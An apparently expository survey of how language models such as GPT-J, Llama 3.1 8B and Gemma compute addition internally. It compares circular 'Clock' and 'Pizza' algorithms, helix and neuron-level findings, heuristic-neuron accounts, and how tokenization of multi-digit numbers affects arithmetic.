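To add two numbers on a circle, a model can add their angles. On the period-10 circle, 47 sits at 252 degrees and 38 at 288. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees represents 5, the last digit of 85. This is called the Clock algorithm because people do the same thing when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. Researchers first found it in small networks trained only on modular addition, which keeps just the remainder of a sum after dividing by a fixed number. They have since looked for it in GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B.

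### Why adding angles takes multiplication

A model's vectors contain coordinates, not angles. To get the coordinates of the sum, it can use the identities

cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x+y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

For angles of 252 and 288 degrees, the cosine of the sum is (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95) = −1, and the sine is (−0.95)(0.31) + (−0.31)(−0.95) = 0. The point (−1, 0) is at 180 degrees, which matches 252 + 288 = 540 degrees after subtracting a full turn of 360.

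Every term multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, and no weighted sum of the two vectors can replace these products. On the circle of period 2, for example, suppose a score for "the sum is even" added one part that depends on a to another that depends on b. The scores for even + even and odd + odd would then have the same total as those for even + odd and odd + even. But the first two sums are even and the other two are odd, so the totals have to differ.

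A transformer can multiply in several places. Attention multiplies the content it copies from a position by a weight, and both depend on the input. An MLP can multiply through its nonlinear function. For example, if a neuron roughly squares its input x + y, the result contains 2xy. Some newer models, including Llama, have gated MLPs, which multiply two numbers directly.

### The Clock in a one-layer network

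In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. Its embeddings contained waves of only six frequencies, five of which mattered in the rest of the network. The periods of these five waves ranged from about 2.2 to 8.1, and other training runs produced different ones. The network needs several waves because a single wave gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At one of the frequencies, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, but at another it scores −0.990.

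Two of the four heads do some of the multiplying. At the "=" token, each head divides its attention between a and b. In simplified form, a gets the share ½ + α(cos wa − cos wb) and b gets the rest, where w is the frequency and α a constant. If the head copies sin wa from one position and sin wb from the other, its output is

½(sin wa + sin wb) + α(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb).

Multiplying out the brackets gives terms that depend on a or b alone, plus −α(sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb), which equals −α sin(w(a+b)). The other two heads mostly amplify the embeddings.

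The MLP carries out the rest of the addition. For 433 of its 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explain over 85% of the variation in activity. Nanda and colleagues then kept only the parts of the MLP's activity that match cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five frequencies. The network's loss, which measures its error, fell by 77%, so the parts they removed had only been adding noise.

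A network can also use a clock to multiply. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that multiplies modulo a prime by adding exponents. For instance, 4 is 2² and 8 is 2³, so 4 × 8 is 2⁵ = 32, which is 10 modulo 11. Earlier researchers found a confusing mix of all frequencies in such networks because they applied the Fourier transform to the numbers in their usual order instead of ordering them by exponent.

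### The Pizza algorithm

Circular embeddings don't guarantee that a network uses the Clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, and in some of them they fixed the attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally. These networks also learned circles, but they used the point halfway between a and b, which lies inside the circle:

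cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines are shaped like pizza slices. For 47 and 38 on the period-10 circle, the midpoint is at 270 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 540 degrees, equivalent to 180 degrees, which is again the position of 5.

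The network can approximately double the angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. A ReLU MLP, which sets negative inputs to zero, can easily compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On the period-10 circle, 7 is opposite 2 and 6 is opposite 1, so both pairs have the same midpoint, the centre, even though their sums are 9 and 7. The right answer's logit is therefore proportional to |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, whereas in the Clock algorithm it doesn't depend on the difference between a and b. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula explained 75%.

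The network also learned circles with half the period, on which numbers opposite each other on the full-period circle share a point. GPT-J and Llama, for example, both have periods 10 and 5. The numbers 7 and 2 are opposite each other on the period-10 circle and share a point on the period-5 circle.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how far attention could depart from equal weights. Networks with freer attention tended to learn the Clock, but wider networks switched to it only when attention was freer still. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly had circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers.

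### GPT-J, step by step

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm on its number helices, the combination of a line and four circles. They patched the components at the "=" token to measure their total effect on the answer. They also used path patching, which measures only what a component adds to the logits directly, without going through later components. GPT-J's 28 layers are numbered from 0 to 27, and the addition goes as follows:

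1. The vectors at the tokens for a and b hold a helix for each number.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the "=" token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a+b.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits, with help from a few heads.

These are the components that matter most:

| Components | Number | Layers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | 11 | mostly 9–14 | helices for a and b |
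| Mixed heads | 4 | 15–18 | helices for a, b and a+b |
| Building MLPs | 4 | 14, 16–18 | helix for a+b |
| Reading MLPs | 7 | 19–23, 26, 27 | logits |
| Output heads | 5 | mostly 24–26 | helix for a+b, sent to the logits |

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and patching these 20 has 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Patching the 11 MLPs has 95% of the effect of patching all 28.

The split at layer 19 shows up in several measurements. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, a helix for a+b fits the output increasingly well, and most of each MLP's effect passes through later components. From layer 19, the helix fits the outputs less well, and more of the effect reaches the logits directly. About 700 neurons produce most of the direct effect on the logits, and 84% of them are after layer 18.

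Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked at individual neurons. About 1% of them (4,587) were enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the test prompts correctly when all the others were fixed at their average activity. They described the input to each of these neurons with a formula:

N(a,b) = Σ [c·t + Σ c_T cos(2π(t − d_T)/T)],

where the outer sum runs over t = a, b and a+b, the inner sum runs over the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the constants are fitted separately for each t. Replacing the real inputs with the formula's values kept about 75% of the performance. The fits for attention were similarly good. The 20 heads kept almost 80% of their effect when the 16 that aren't mixed could output only the helix for their type.

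Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the middle MLPs take in the helices for a and b and output a helix for a+b, but they say they don't know exactly how the MLPs do this. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities, which would require multiplying components of the two helices, but they could not isolate that calculation.

The Pizza algorithm also starts with circles for a and b and can end with a circle for a+b, so the evidence from GPT-J doesn't rule it out. Comparing pairs with the same sum but different distances between a and b could distinguish it from the Clock algorithm. On the period-100 circle, 70 and 20 are opposite each other, while 46 and 44 are close together. The Pizza algorithm would produce a much weaker wave of period 100 for 70 + 20 than for 46 + 44, while the Clock algorithm would produce equally strong waves for both.

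GPT-J's mistakes suggest which stage is least reliable. When it answers with a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Answers that are 10 too low are not especially common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, as they should be if the middle MLPs were failing to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore suspect the later stage, which turns the helix into logits. The logits have a strong period of 10 and tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high.

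"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also found a helix for a+b in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but in Llama it had less effect on the answer. The paper suggests that Llama may use a modified algorithm because of its gated MLPs.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to a single MLP, in layer 18. They used distributed alignment search to find directions that hold the two inputs and the result, then tried to swap the contents of these directions between prompts. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, they could swap either input separately just before this MLP, with 93 to 99% success. Just after it, they could no longer swap the inputs cleanly, but they could swap the result.

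To find the neurons responsible, the researchers measured how much of each neuron's output lies in the directions that hold the sum. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, scored above a threshold they chose by eye. The table shows Llama's accuracy with these 28 set to zero, and with all the other neurons in the same MLP set to zero instead.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed |
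|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 81% | 51% |

Both tests left all other layers working. The 28 neurons can therefore do most of what this MLP contributes, but they still depend on earlier layers for their inputs and on later ones to produce the answer. The model also has other ways to compute the sum, since its accuracy without these neurons was 24%, far above the 0.5% expected from guessing. When only the 28 remained in the MLP, most of the additional errors were in sums of two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

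The neurons fall into six groups, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. As the sum increases, each neuron's activity rises and falls with its group's period, and its output goes to the circle with the same period. Reversing the sign of all 28 neurons' activity lowered accuracy on addition to 3%, further than removing them did. This makes sense because reversing a wave moves the result to the opposite side of its circle, where it supports wrong answers.

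### How a gated neuron multiplies

A neuron in GPT-J's MLPs transforms a single weighted sum of the vector h, but a gated neuron computes two and multiplies them:

output = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h) × d,

where g, u and d are the neuron's own weight vectors. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The product in front of d is the neuron's activity, and d is the direction in which its output goes.

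If g responds to one input and u to the other, the neuron multiplies information about the two inputs. One of the period-5 neurons does this in questions about hours. Its gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and u responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, as 6 and 11 do. Feucht and colleagues found this kind of split in 17 of the 28 neurons for hours.

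Many neurons compute the sum together. Each one contributes an arrow on its group's circle, with a fixed direction and a length that depends on the neuron's activity, and the arrows in a group add up. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows of the period-5 group together point approximately to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The groups for periods 2, 10 and 20 also point in the right direction, while those for 50 and 100 are almost inactive.

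The group for period 2 consists of the two odd-even neurons, whose outputs push in opposite directions. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other only when two even numbers make an even sum. Together they separate the answer from the numbers one above and one below it.

This explanation comes closer to the multiplication step than the one for GPT-J, but it works best for hours, months and weekdays. In plain sums such as "47+38=", g and u each respond to both numbers in all 28 neurons. Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that split neurons take advantage of multiplication.

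*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found similar neurons with a different method. It traced which neurons contribute to the answer in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, without looking for waves. Some of these neurons respond to the last digit of the sum, like features that Ameisen and colleagues reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025.

### Why months use the same neurons

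To find the month six months after August, Llama uses these neurons to compute the plain sum 6 + 8 = 14. Goodfire suggests that training favours such reuse because a network has to learn all its tasks with a limited number of parameters.

Patching works in both directions. When Feucht and colleagues patched the result of a plain sum into questions about months, weekdays or hours, the model gave the corresponding month, day or hour at least 40% of the time. When they patched the result from a question about months into a plain sum, the model output the unreduced sum from the month question, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and the patch never made a month more likely. Questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching their results produced different numbers, so the model hasn't yet reduced 15 to 3 at this stage.

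Llama's errors fit this account. It answers every question correctly when the sum is at most 12, but only 55% of those with a larger sum. If it were going around a circle of months, both kinds of question should be equally easy. It gets "twenty months after October" wrong, for example, but patching often shows that it had computed the correct sum, 30. For the questions about months that it answered incorrectly, the correct sum appeared in 63% of the patches, so the error often comes from converting the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model does this conversion.

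For weekdays, the patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5 rather than 1. Feucht and colleagues suggest that people have no standard numbering for weekdays, and they don't claim to understand the one that Llama uses.

They also tested the circles directly, using probes trained only on plain sums. When they moved the model's position on each circle to a chosen number, the model tended to answer with the matching month, such as "June" for 6, whatever the question was. They had to make the circles ten times their natural size to get this effect, and even then it varied between prompts. It worked well for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". The circles in layer 18 clearly influence the answer, but at their natural size they probably don't determine it alone.

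### Attention or MLPs?

In GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, MLPs seem to compute the sum, including its exact remainders. But Zhou and colleagues concluded from filtering experiments that the remainders come mainly from attention in their fine-tuned GPT-2-XL.

Zhou and colleagues measured what each module adds to the logits, which may not fully show where remainders are computed, because a head can add a remainder that it didn't compute. In GPT-J, for example, MLPs build the helix for a+b, and output heads then send it to the logits. In GPT-2-XL, one of the clearest examples of attention adding remainders is in layer 40 of 48, late enough for earlier MLPs to have computed them. The MLPs in the last 15 layers also add strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

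The filter may also have removed the remainders of a and b before any MLP could add them. Information about a and b can reach the last token only through attention, which Zhou and colleagues filtered in every layer. But the filter changes only the directions that directly affect the logits, so it would have removed the remainders only if attention carries them in those directions.

Removing short waves from the MLP outputs alone hardly lowered GPT-2-XL's accuracy, which is harder to explain if MLPs do all the exact work. The MLPs might write the remainders in directions that the filter doesn't affect, and later heads might pass them on. Or some heads might multiply, as two heads do in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

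The models may also differ, as the small networks do. GPT-2-XL had been fine-tuned on addition alone, which could have strengthened a mechanism that is weak in other language models. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a small transformer that adds numbers and variables, and found that the MLP after attention computes the sum together with the content that attention copies, and that this MLP is critical.

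For language models without such fine-tuning, evidence from two models favours MLPs. In Llama, removing 28 neurons from one MLP makes most sums fail. Attention could still do some of the exact calculation, for instance in GPT-J's four mixed heads. To settle the question for GPT-2-XL, researchers could filter attention only in the layers after a and b have reached the last token. If accuracy still fell, they could fix the earlier MLPs at their average activity and check whether the heads still produce the right remainders.

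## Does the model compute with the shapes that researchers find?

Researchers who study the neurons that add numbers tend to find the kind of mechanism they look for, whether waves or simple rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method, such as column addition, or memorised sums. On their account, thousands of neurons each respond to a narrow pattern, such as "the answer is between 150 and 180", and slightly raise the logits of the answers that fit.

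### Thousands of narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J problems with two numbers up to 300 and one of the four basic operations. In Llama 3 8B, a probe could read the answer at the last token only from layer 16 onwards, so they looked for the responsible neurons there. They kept the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5%, and fixed the others at their average activity. The right answer's logit stayed close to the highest logit. This measure is lenient because a right answer that comes a close second scores almost as well as one that comes first.

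They sorted the neurons into five kinds:

| Kind | The neuron is active when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number lies in an interval | the answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | a number leaves a certain remainder | the first number is even |
| Digit pattern | certain digits match | 1 in the hundreds and 2 in the units |
| Identical numbers | both inputs are the same | 68 − 68 |
| Several results (division only) | the answer is one of a few unrelated numbers | 4, 5 or 7 |

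The problem 226 − 68 = 158 fits the first two examples. Neurons that respond to only one of the inputs often pass information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers.

To test whether a neuron followed a rule, Nikankin and colleagues compared the problems that fit the rule with an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active. They accepted the rule if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. For rules about the answer, they first multiplied the neuron's activity by its effect on the right answer's logit. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 selected neurons in Llama 3 8B matched at least one rule. But their long list of rules includes 83 remainders for each input and for the answer, so a neuron with almost any regular pattern would probably match at least one.

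The ablations are stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. For each problem, the researchers then switched off neurons from all the rules it fits. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules don't fit. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer from the fitting rules was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, even at a checkpoint less than a fifth of the way through training. The labels therefore predict which problems a neuron matters for.

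They are less useful for predicting mistakes. Problems that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong, but this measure doesn't include how strongly the same neurons push towards a rival answer, such as one that is 10 too high.

### Is "ends in 5" a rule or a wave?

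Suppose a neuron's activity is a smooth, non-negative wave with period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 5. Suppose also that the neuron raises the logits of possible answers in the same pattern. The neuron is still 90% as active for sums ending in 4 or 6 as at its peak. But the labelling procedure would select only the problems with the highest activity, which are exactly those with sums ending in 5, and record a perfect match. It could also label a wave of period 2 as a rule about even numbers and a wave of period 100 as a rule about the tens digit.

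A strict rule is also a sum of waves, like any function of the last digit. If m = n − 5, a function that is 1 for numbers ending in 5 and 0 for all others is

1/10 + (1/5)·[cos(2πm/10) + cos(4πm/10) + cos(6πm/10) + cos(8πm/10)] + (1/10)·cos(πm).

The period-10 wave is only one component of the "ends in 5" pattern, and the waves of periods 5, 3.33 and 2.5 are equally strong. "Ends in 5" and "period 10" therefore differ only in how sharp the peak is. This sharpness could be measured from the neuron's activity on sums ending in 4 and 6, which the labels don't include. Llama 3.1 8B's 28 addition neurons, which Feucht and colleagues describe as waves, would probably mostly get labels for remainders and digit patterns.

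The accounts still disagree about how the neurons work together. If the model adds on circles, neurons with the same period should coordinate so that their combined output points to the sum. The neurons in Llama do this, but neurons that followed unrelated rules wouldn't have to. Some rules also don't fit the wave account well, such as a neuron that detects identical numbers, which depends on the difference between the inputs, not their sum. Nikankin and colleagues also evidently found neurons for remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, since they kept these divisors on their list but dropped 12 and 14 because no neurons matched. They accept that models use Fourier features, but consider them only part of the mechanism.

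Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the rules are fragments of digit-by-digit circuits. They inspected high-scoring neurons in Llama 3 8B and found, for example, a neuron for even answers in the group that handles units and one for answers from 900 to 999 in the group that handles hundreds. However, they had chosen the neurons in each group for their sensitivity to that digit position, which almost guarantees this result. The finding shows that the two descriptions are compatible, but not that the neurons form an organised circuit.

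### The same neurons in code and word problems

A model might use one set of rules for "47+38=" and another for a word problem about 47 apples. Llama 3 8B's accuracy certainly depends on the format. It gets 75% of multiplications right when they are written in symbols, 97% in Python code and 65% in word problems. To find out whether the neurons differ too, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) identified the most important neurons separately for each format in three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their paper is called *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*

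The three lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons are also the most widely shared. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons shared across lists of 100 to 500 per layer were almost enough on their own for addition and subtraction, as long as attention and the earlier layers stayed intact. Removing these shared neurons hurt performance much more than removing the same number of random neurons.

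The researchers then looked at problems that the model solved in code or words but not in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. The table also shows how many of the shared neurons had the same kinds of label in all three formats.

| Operation | Failures repaired | Same labels |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | over 97% | 53.9% |
| Subtraction | over 97% | 23.5% |
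| Multiplication | 80–85% | 20.1% |
| Division | about 90% from words, less consistent from code | 24.8% |

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state. The repairs are good evidence that the neurons express answers in the same way across formats, but weaker evidence that they calculate them in the same way. The successful run has already worked out the answer, and many of these neurons directly raise the answer's logit, so copying their activity could simply insert the answer, however the model computed it.

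The labels also vary more between formats than one would expect from the word "invariant". A neuron can have several labels, so an exact match is a strict test, and the labels for any two formats overlapped by 75% on average. Among the neurons shared for addition, more were labelled with a digit pattern or remainder of the answer than with a range. Many of these patterns repeat at regular intervals, as expected under the wave account.

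### Whose shape is it?

Even if the neurons and the waves are the same mechanism, researchers can attribute a shape to the wrong quantity. In 23 × 17 = 391, the answer ends in 1 because 3 × 7 = 21. A probe for the answer's last digit might therefore be reading the partial product, 21. Kumar and colleagues test for this in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B, using the vectors at "=" in problems that the model answers correctly. For the last digit of a product, their test works as follows:

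1. Average the vectors of all problems whose answers end in 0, those whose answers end in 1, and so on. The digit counts as decodable if the ten averages differ more along some direction than they do after shuffling the labels.
2. Compare possible shapes within these directions, including a line, a circle, a helix, a torus and a ribbon. The best one has to fit clearly better than a smooth cubic curve with no periodic part.
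3. Remove the directions that encode related quantities, here the two numbers, their units digits, the partial product and the carry. If the shape's advantage over the cubic curve grows, the digit owns the shape. Otherwise, it inherits the shape from the related quantities.
4. Set the vector's coordinates in the shape's directions to their average. The shape counts as used if this changes the right answer's logit by at least 0.5 more than the same edit in random directions.

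The last digit can be decoded in all three models. Its best shape is a ribbon in GPT-J and Llama and a torus in Pythia, and it inherits that shape in each model. Its average effect on the logit passes the fourth test in GPT-J and Pythia but not in Llama.

Kumar and colleagues applied this to 108 quantities at five layers, preprocessing the vectors in three ways. They call each combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing a cell. Without preprocessing, 89% of the cells were decodable. Decodability is a weak criterion here, because classes can have different averages without being separable, as the LSTM's number embeddings showed.

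### Ribbons and tori

All 338 strongly supported comparisons selected a ribbon or a torus. A torus combines two circles with different periods. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the number, and uses five functions of the number v:

s, cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), s·cos(2πv/T) and s·sin(2πv/T),

where s is v rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and T is the period. With the last two removed, it is an ordinary helix.

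The ribbon and the torus have the most functions of any candidate, with five and four, while the helix has three and the circle two. The method penalises unneeded flexibility, but with thousands of problems, even a small improvement in fit can outweigh the penalty. The candidates also didn't include a helix with four circles, like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J. The result therefore shows that one circle or a helix with one period is too simple, but not that a ribbon is better than the four-circle helix.

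### Inherited shapes can still matter

Of the 1,330 cells that received an ownership verdict, 81% had inherited their shape. None of the 217 cells for answer digits and carries owned its shape. For the last digit of a product, arithmetic almost guarantees a verdict of inherited. The mean vector for answers ending in 1 is a weighted average of the mean vectors for the partial products 1, 21 and 81, so removing the directions for partial products also removes the directions for the digit. A model that computed the digit and put it on its own circle would get the same verdict.

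Inherited shapes affected the answer about as often as owned ones (42% and 41% of cells). Across all 1,330 cells, ablating every direction the probe found lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Ablating only the shape's directions (at most five) lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. This share ranged from 32% for addition in Llama to 70% for addition in GPT-J.

Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests. One of them is for the sum of the tens digits (4 + 3 = 7 for 47 + 38) at layer 20 of GPT-J. The representation of this sum forms a ribbon that winds around twice, and it became clearer when the researchers removed the directions for the two tens digits. Ablating the ribbon's directions lowered accuracy by 35.5 points. Kumar and colleagues interpret the ribbon as a code for the column sum.

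Another plausible explanation is that the ribbon is the helix for a+b that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in the same model. The list of related quantities for the column sum contains only the two tens digits, not the full sum, 85. As the full sum goes from 0 to 198, it travels twice around a circle of period 100, just like the ribbon. Removing the tens digits would hardly affect this circle, because the positions on it almost cancel out when averaged over every possible second number. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete list can produce a false verdict of ownership, and that removing related quantities can delete some of a quantity's own directions.

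The count of 46 probably underestimates how many shapes matter, since a cell fails if it narrowly misses any one threshold. Fewer than half of the 108 quantities have a list of related quantities, and the rest couldn't receive an ownership verdict. The test also covers only the "=" token, so it doesn't assess the circles at "47" and "38" that the model starts from. The fourth stage edits the directions that a shape occupies without moving the vector along the shape, so it can't show whether the curve itself matters.

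### One number, four routes

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) starts with directions that control the answer and then studies their geometry. The researchers tested Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that accepts text and images, on addition and subtraction problems with answers from 0 to 99, presented as text or pictures. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they trained a set of 22 directions at layer 43 of 48, just before the model starts its answer. When they swapped the coordinates in these directions between two problems, the model gave the other problem's answer 69 to 86% of the time.

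The swap kept only 53.2% of its effect when the researchers used directions trained on typed problems for pictures, or the reverse, with the same operation. It kept 91.4% after they fitted a rotation and a single change of scale between the two sets of coordinates, and only slightly more, 96.3%, with an unrestricted linear map. The numbers therefore have nearly the same arrangement in both formats but are represented along different directions. Comparing distances alone would not reveal this difference in direction, because rotation doesn't change distances.

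This is consistent with the finding that symbols, code and word problems share neurons. Shared neurons suggest shared directions, because a neuron always writes in the same direction, but those three formats are all text. Within one format in Gemma, directions trained on addition kept 77% of their effect on subtraction and vice versa.

The arrangements might match only because the model is about to write the same digit. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so it starts 52 with a 5. Juan and colleagues therefore split the 22 directions into nine that align with the logits of the ten digits and 13 that have no direct effect on those logits. After aligning two conditions on some numbers, they could still use the 13 directions to pick out other numbers correctly from 20 candidates 75.5% of the time. A single common frame for all four conditions did about as well as a separate map for each pair.

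The model also uses the 13 directions. The researchers took a problem such as 17 + 14 and inserted the nine coordinates from a problem with the answer 52 and the coordinates along the 13 directions from one with the answer 57. The model then wrote 57 in 69% of cases, compared with 9% when the 13 coordinates came from an unrelated number. When the researchers supplied the first digit, which both answers share, the model's next digit matched the number inserted along the 13 directions 77.6% of the time. The model seems to hold the whole number in these directions while it writes the first digit. The main findings also held in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

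It is less clear whether this shared frame consists of circles. The 11 directions that aligned best with waves had only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. This may be because Llama has to produce the whole number at once, whereas Gemma needs only the tens digit at this point. However, Juan and colleagues fitted a rotation that takes each number to the next in typed additions, and it correctly identified the next number in 65 to 70% of test cases across the conditions. Adding 1 on a set of circles is a rotation, so we would expect this result from circles, but a rotation in 22 dimensions is flexible enough to fit other arrangements too.

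### An intervention that could settle it

In a decisive experiment, researchers would move a number's representation along its supposed shape and predict exactly which wrong answer the model will give. Pushing the representation in one fixed direction isn't enough, as with years that lie on a curve. On the helix (t, cos t, sin t), an example from *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changing only the first coordinate from 47 to 50 leaves the angle at 47. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* adds the criterion that the model's output probabilities should pass through the same intermediate patterns that occur without intervention.

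With numbers, one can also separate size from remainders. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's whole vector with their helix formula, they changed both together. A sharper version would edit the vector at "47" in "47+38=", before attention copies it to the last token. If the model combines a rough size with exact remainders, it should respond like this:

| Edit at "47" | Predicted answer |
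|---|---|
| Move everything to 55 | 93 |
| Move only the circles for 2, 5 and 10 to 55 | 83 |
| Move only the line and the circle for 100 to 57 | 95 |
| Shrink the circles for 2, 5 and 10 to their centres | near 85, with an unreliable last digit |

The second prediction is the most informative. The remainders imply a last digit of 3, and 83 is the number ending in 3 that is closest to the unchanged rough size of 85. A model that treated the edit as adding 8 would answer 93.

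Researchers should keep the circles at their natural size, unlike in the steering experiments on Llama, which enlarged them tenfold. They should also fit the circles on numbers that aren't in the test, and repeat the edits in word problems and code. A failed prediction wouldn't rule out that the model computes with the circles, since it might have another copy of the number elsewhere.

A correct answer could also be misleading, because an edit can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Kumar and colleagues note that comparing an edit with edits in random directions doesn't rule this out. Researchers could check by recording the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled. After the second edit, neurons for "the sum ends in 5" should become less active and those for "the sum ends in 3" more active, by about as much as when the prompt itself changes from 47+38 to 45+38. If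 they did, the rules and the waves would be two descriptions of one mechanism. If the answer changed to 83 without those neurons responding, the circles would be affecting the answer by another route.

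## What happens when a number spans several tokens?

Llama 3 uses three-digit tokens, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* reports that OpenAI's recent open models do too. Even these tokenizers have to split every number in 4,876 + 3,158 = 8,034. The model then has to work out what each piece stands for and write the answer from left to right, even though carries move from right to left.

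### Cutting from the left or the right

A tokenizer that makes three-digit chunks can start from either end:

| Chunks start from | Inputs | First answer token | Second answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left | 487, 6 and 315, 8 | 803 (487 + 315 + 1) | 4 (from 6 + 8 = 14) |
| The right | 4, 876 and 3, 158 | 8 (4 + 3 + 1) | 034 (from 876 + 158 = 1,034) |

Either way, the first token depends on a carry from digits that the model writes later. In this sum, the carry is easier to find with chunks from the left, because 6 + 8 is enough to produce it.

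Splitting numbers into three-digit chunks from the left causes trouble when the numbers differ in length. For 4,876 + 158 = 5,034, the chunks are 487 and 6 for the first number and 158 for the second. The 487 is in tens and the 158 is in ones, so the model has to treat 158 as 15 and 8 before adding. Splitting from the right lines up 876 with 158. A similar problem occurs when the answer is longer than the numbers being added. In 6,876 + 5,158 = 12,034, the first chunks and the carry add up to 1,203, but the answer's tokens from the left are 120 and 34, so the 3 belongs to the second token.

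*IGC* (2025), which adds a calculator module to Llama 3.1 8B, notes that this model splits numbers into tokens from the left. Finding the token that holds the hundreds digit, for example, therefore requires the length of the whole number.

Singh and Strouse measured the effect in 2024 by adding commas to the numbers they gave an OpenAI model, which made its tokenizer split the digits into groups from the right. With eight worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Commas also change how the prompt looks, but after running controls, they concluded that the grouping caused the improvement.

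Splitting numbers into three-digit tokens from the right also suits periodic representations, because the answer's last token is then a sum modulo 1,000. Training on multi-token addition can produce periodic embeddings through this modular arithmetic.

### Putting the pieces together

The vector at "487" is the same in 487, 4,876 and 487,600, so the model can compute the chunk's place value only at a later token.

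The probes described earlier suggest that it does so early, because the digits were readable from layer 3 in Mistral 7B and the overall size by layer 10 in Llama-2-7B. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports similar depths for English words that span several tokens. The twelve models it studied combined the pieces at the word's last token within the first 6 to 30% of their layers, or roughly layers 2 to 10 in a 32-layer model. A few attention heads bring a weak signal from the preceding piece, and an MLP combines it with the last piece's embedding. Models may process numbers the same way, but the study covers only words.

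Štefánik and colleagues tested numbers of two to six tokens in news text. Their sinusoidal probe recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy from Llama 3.2 1B's vector at the last token. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, and was close to zero for the token five places before the last. The last vector of a number like 4,876 therefore encodes both of its tokens, but the last vector of a number in the trillions probably doesn't encode all of its tokens clearly.

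Some of this may not be specific to numbers, since models may simply copy recent tokens forward. The researchers also used TunedLens, a general tool that translates intermediate vectors into next-token predictions, and could sometimes recover ordinary words from five positions earlier.

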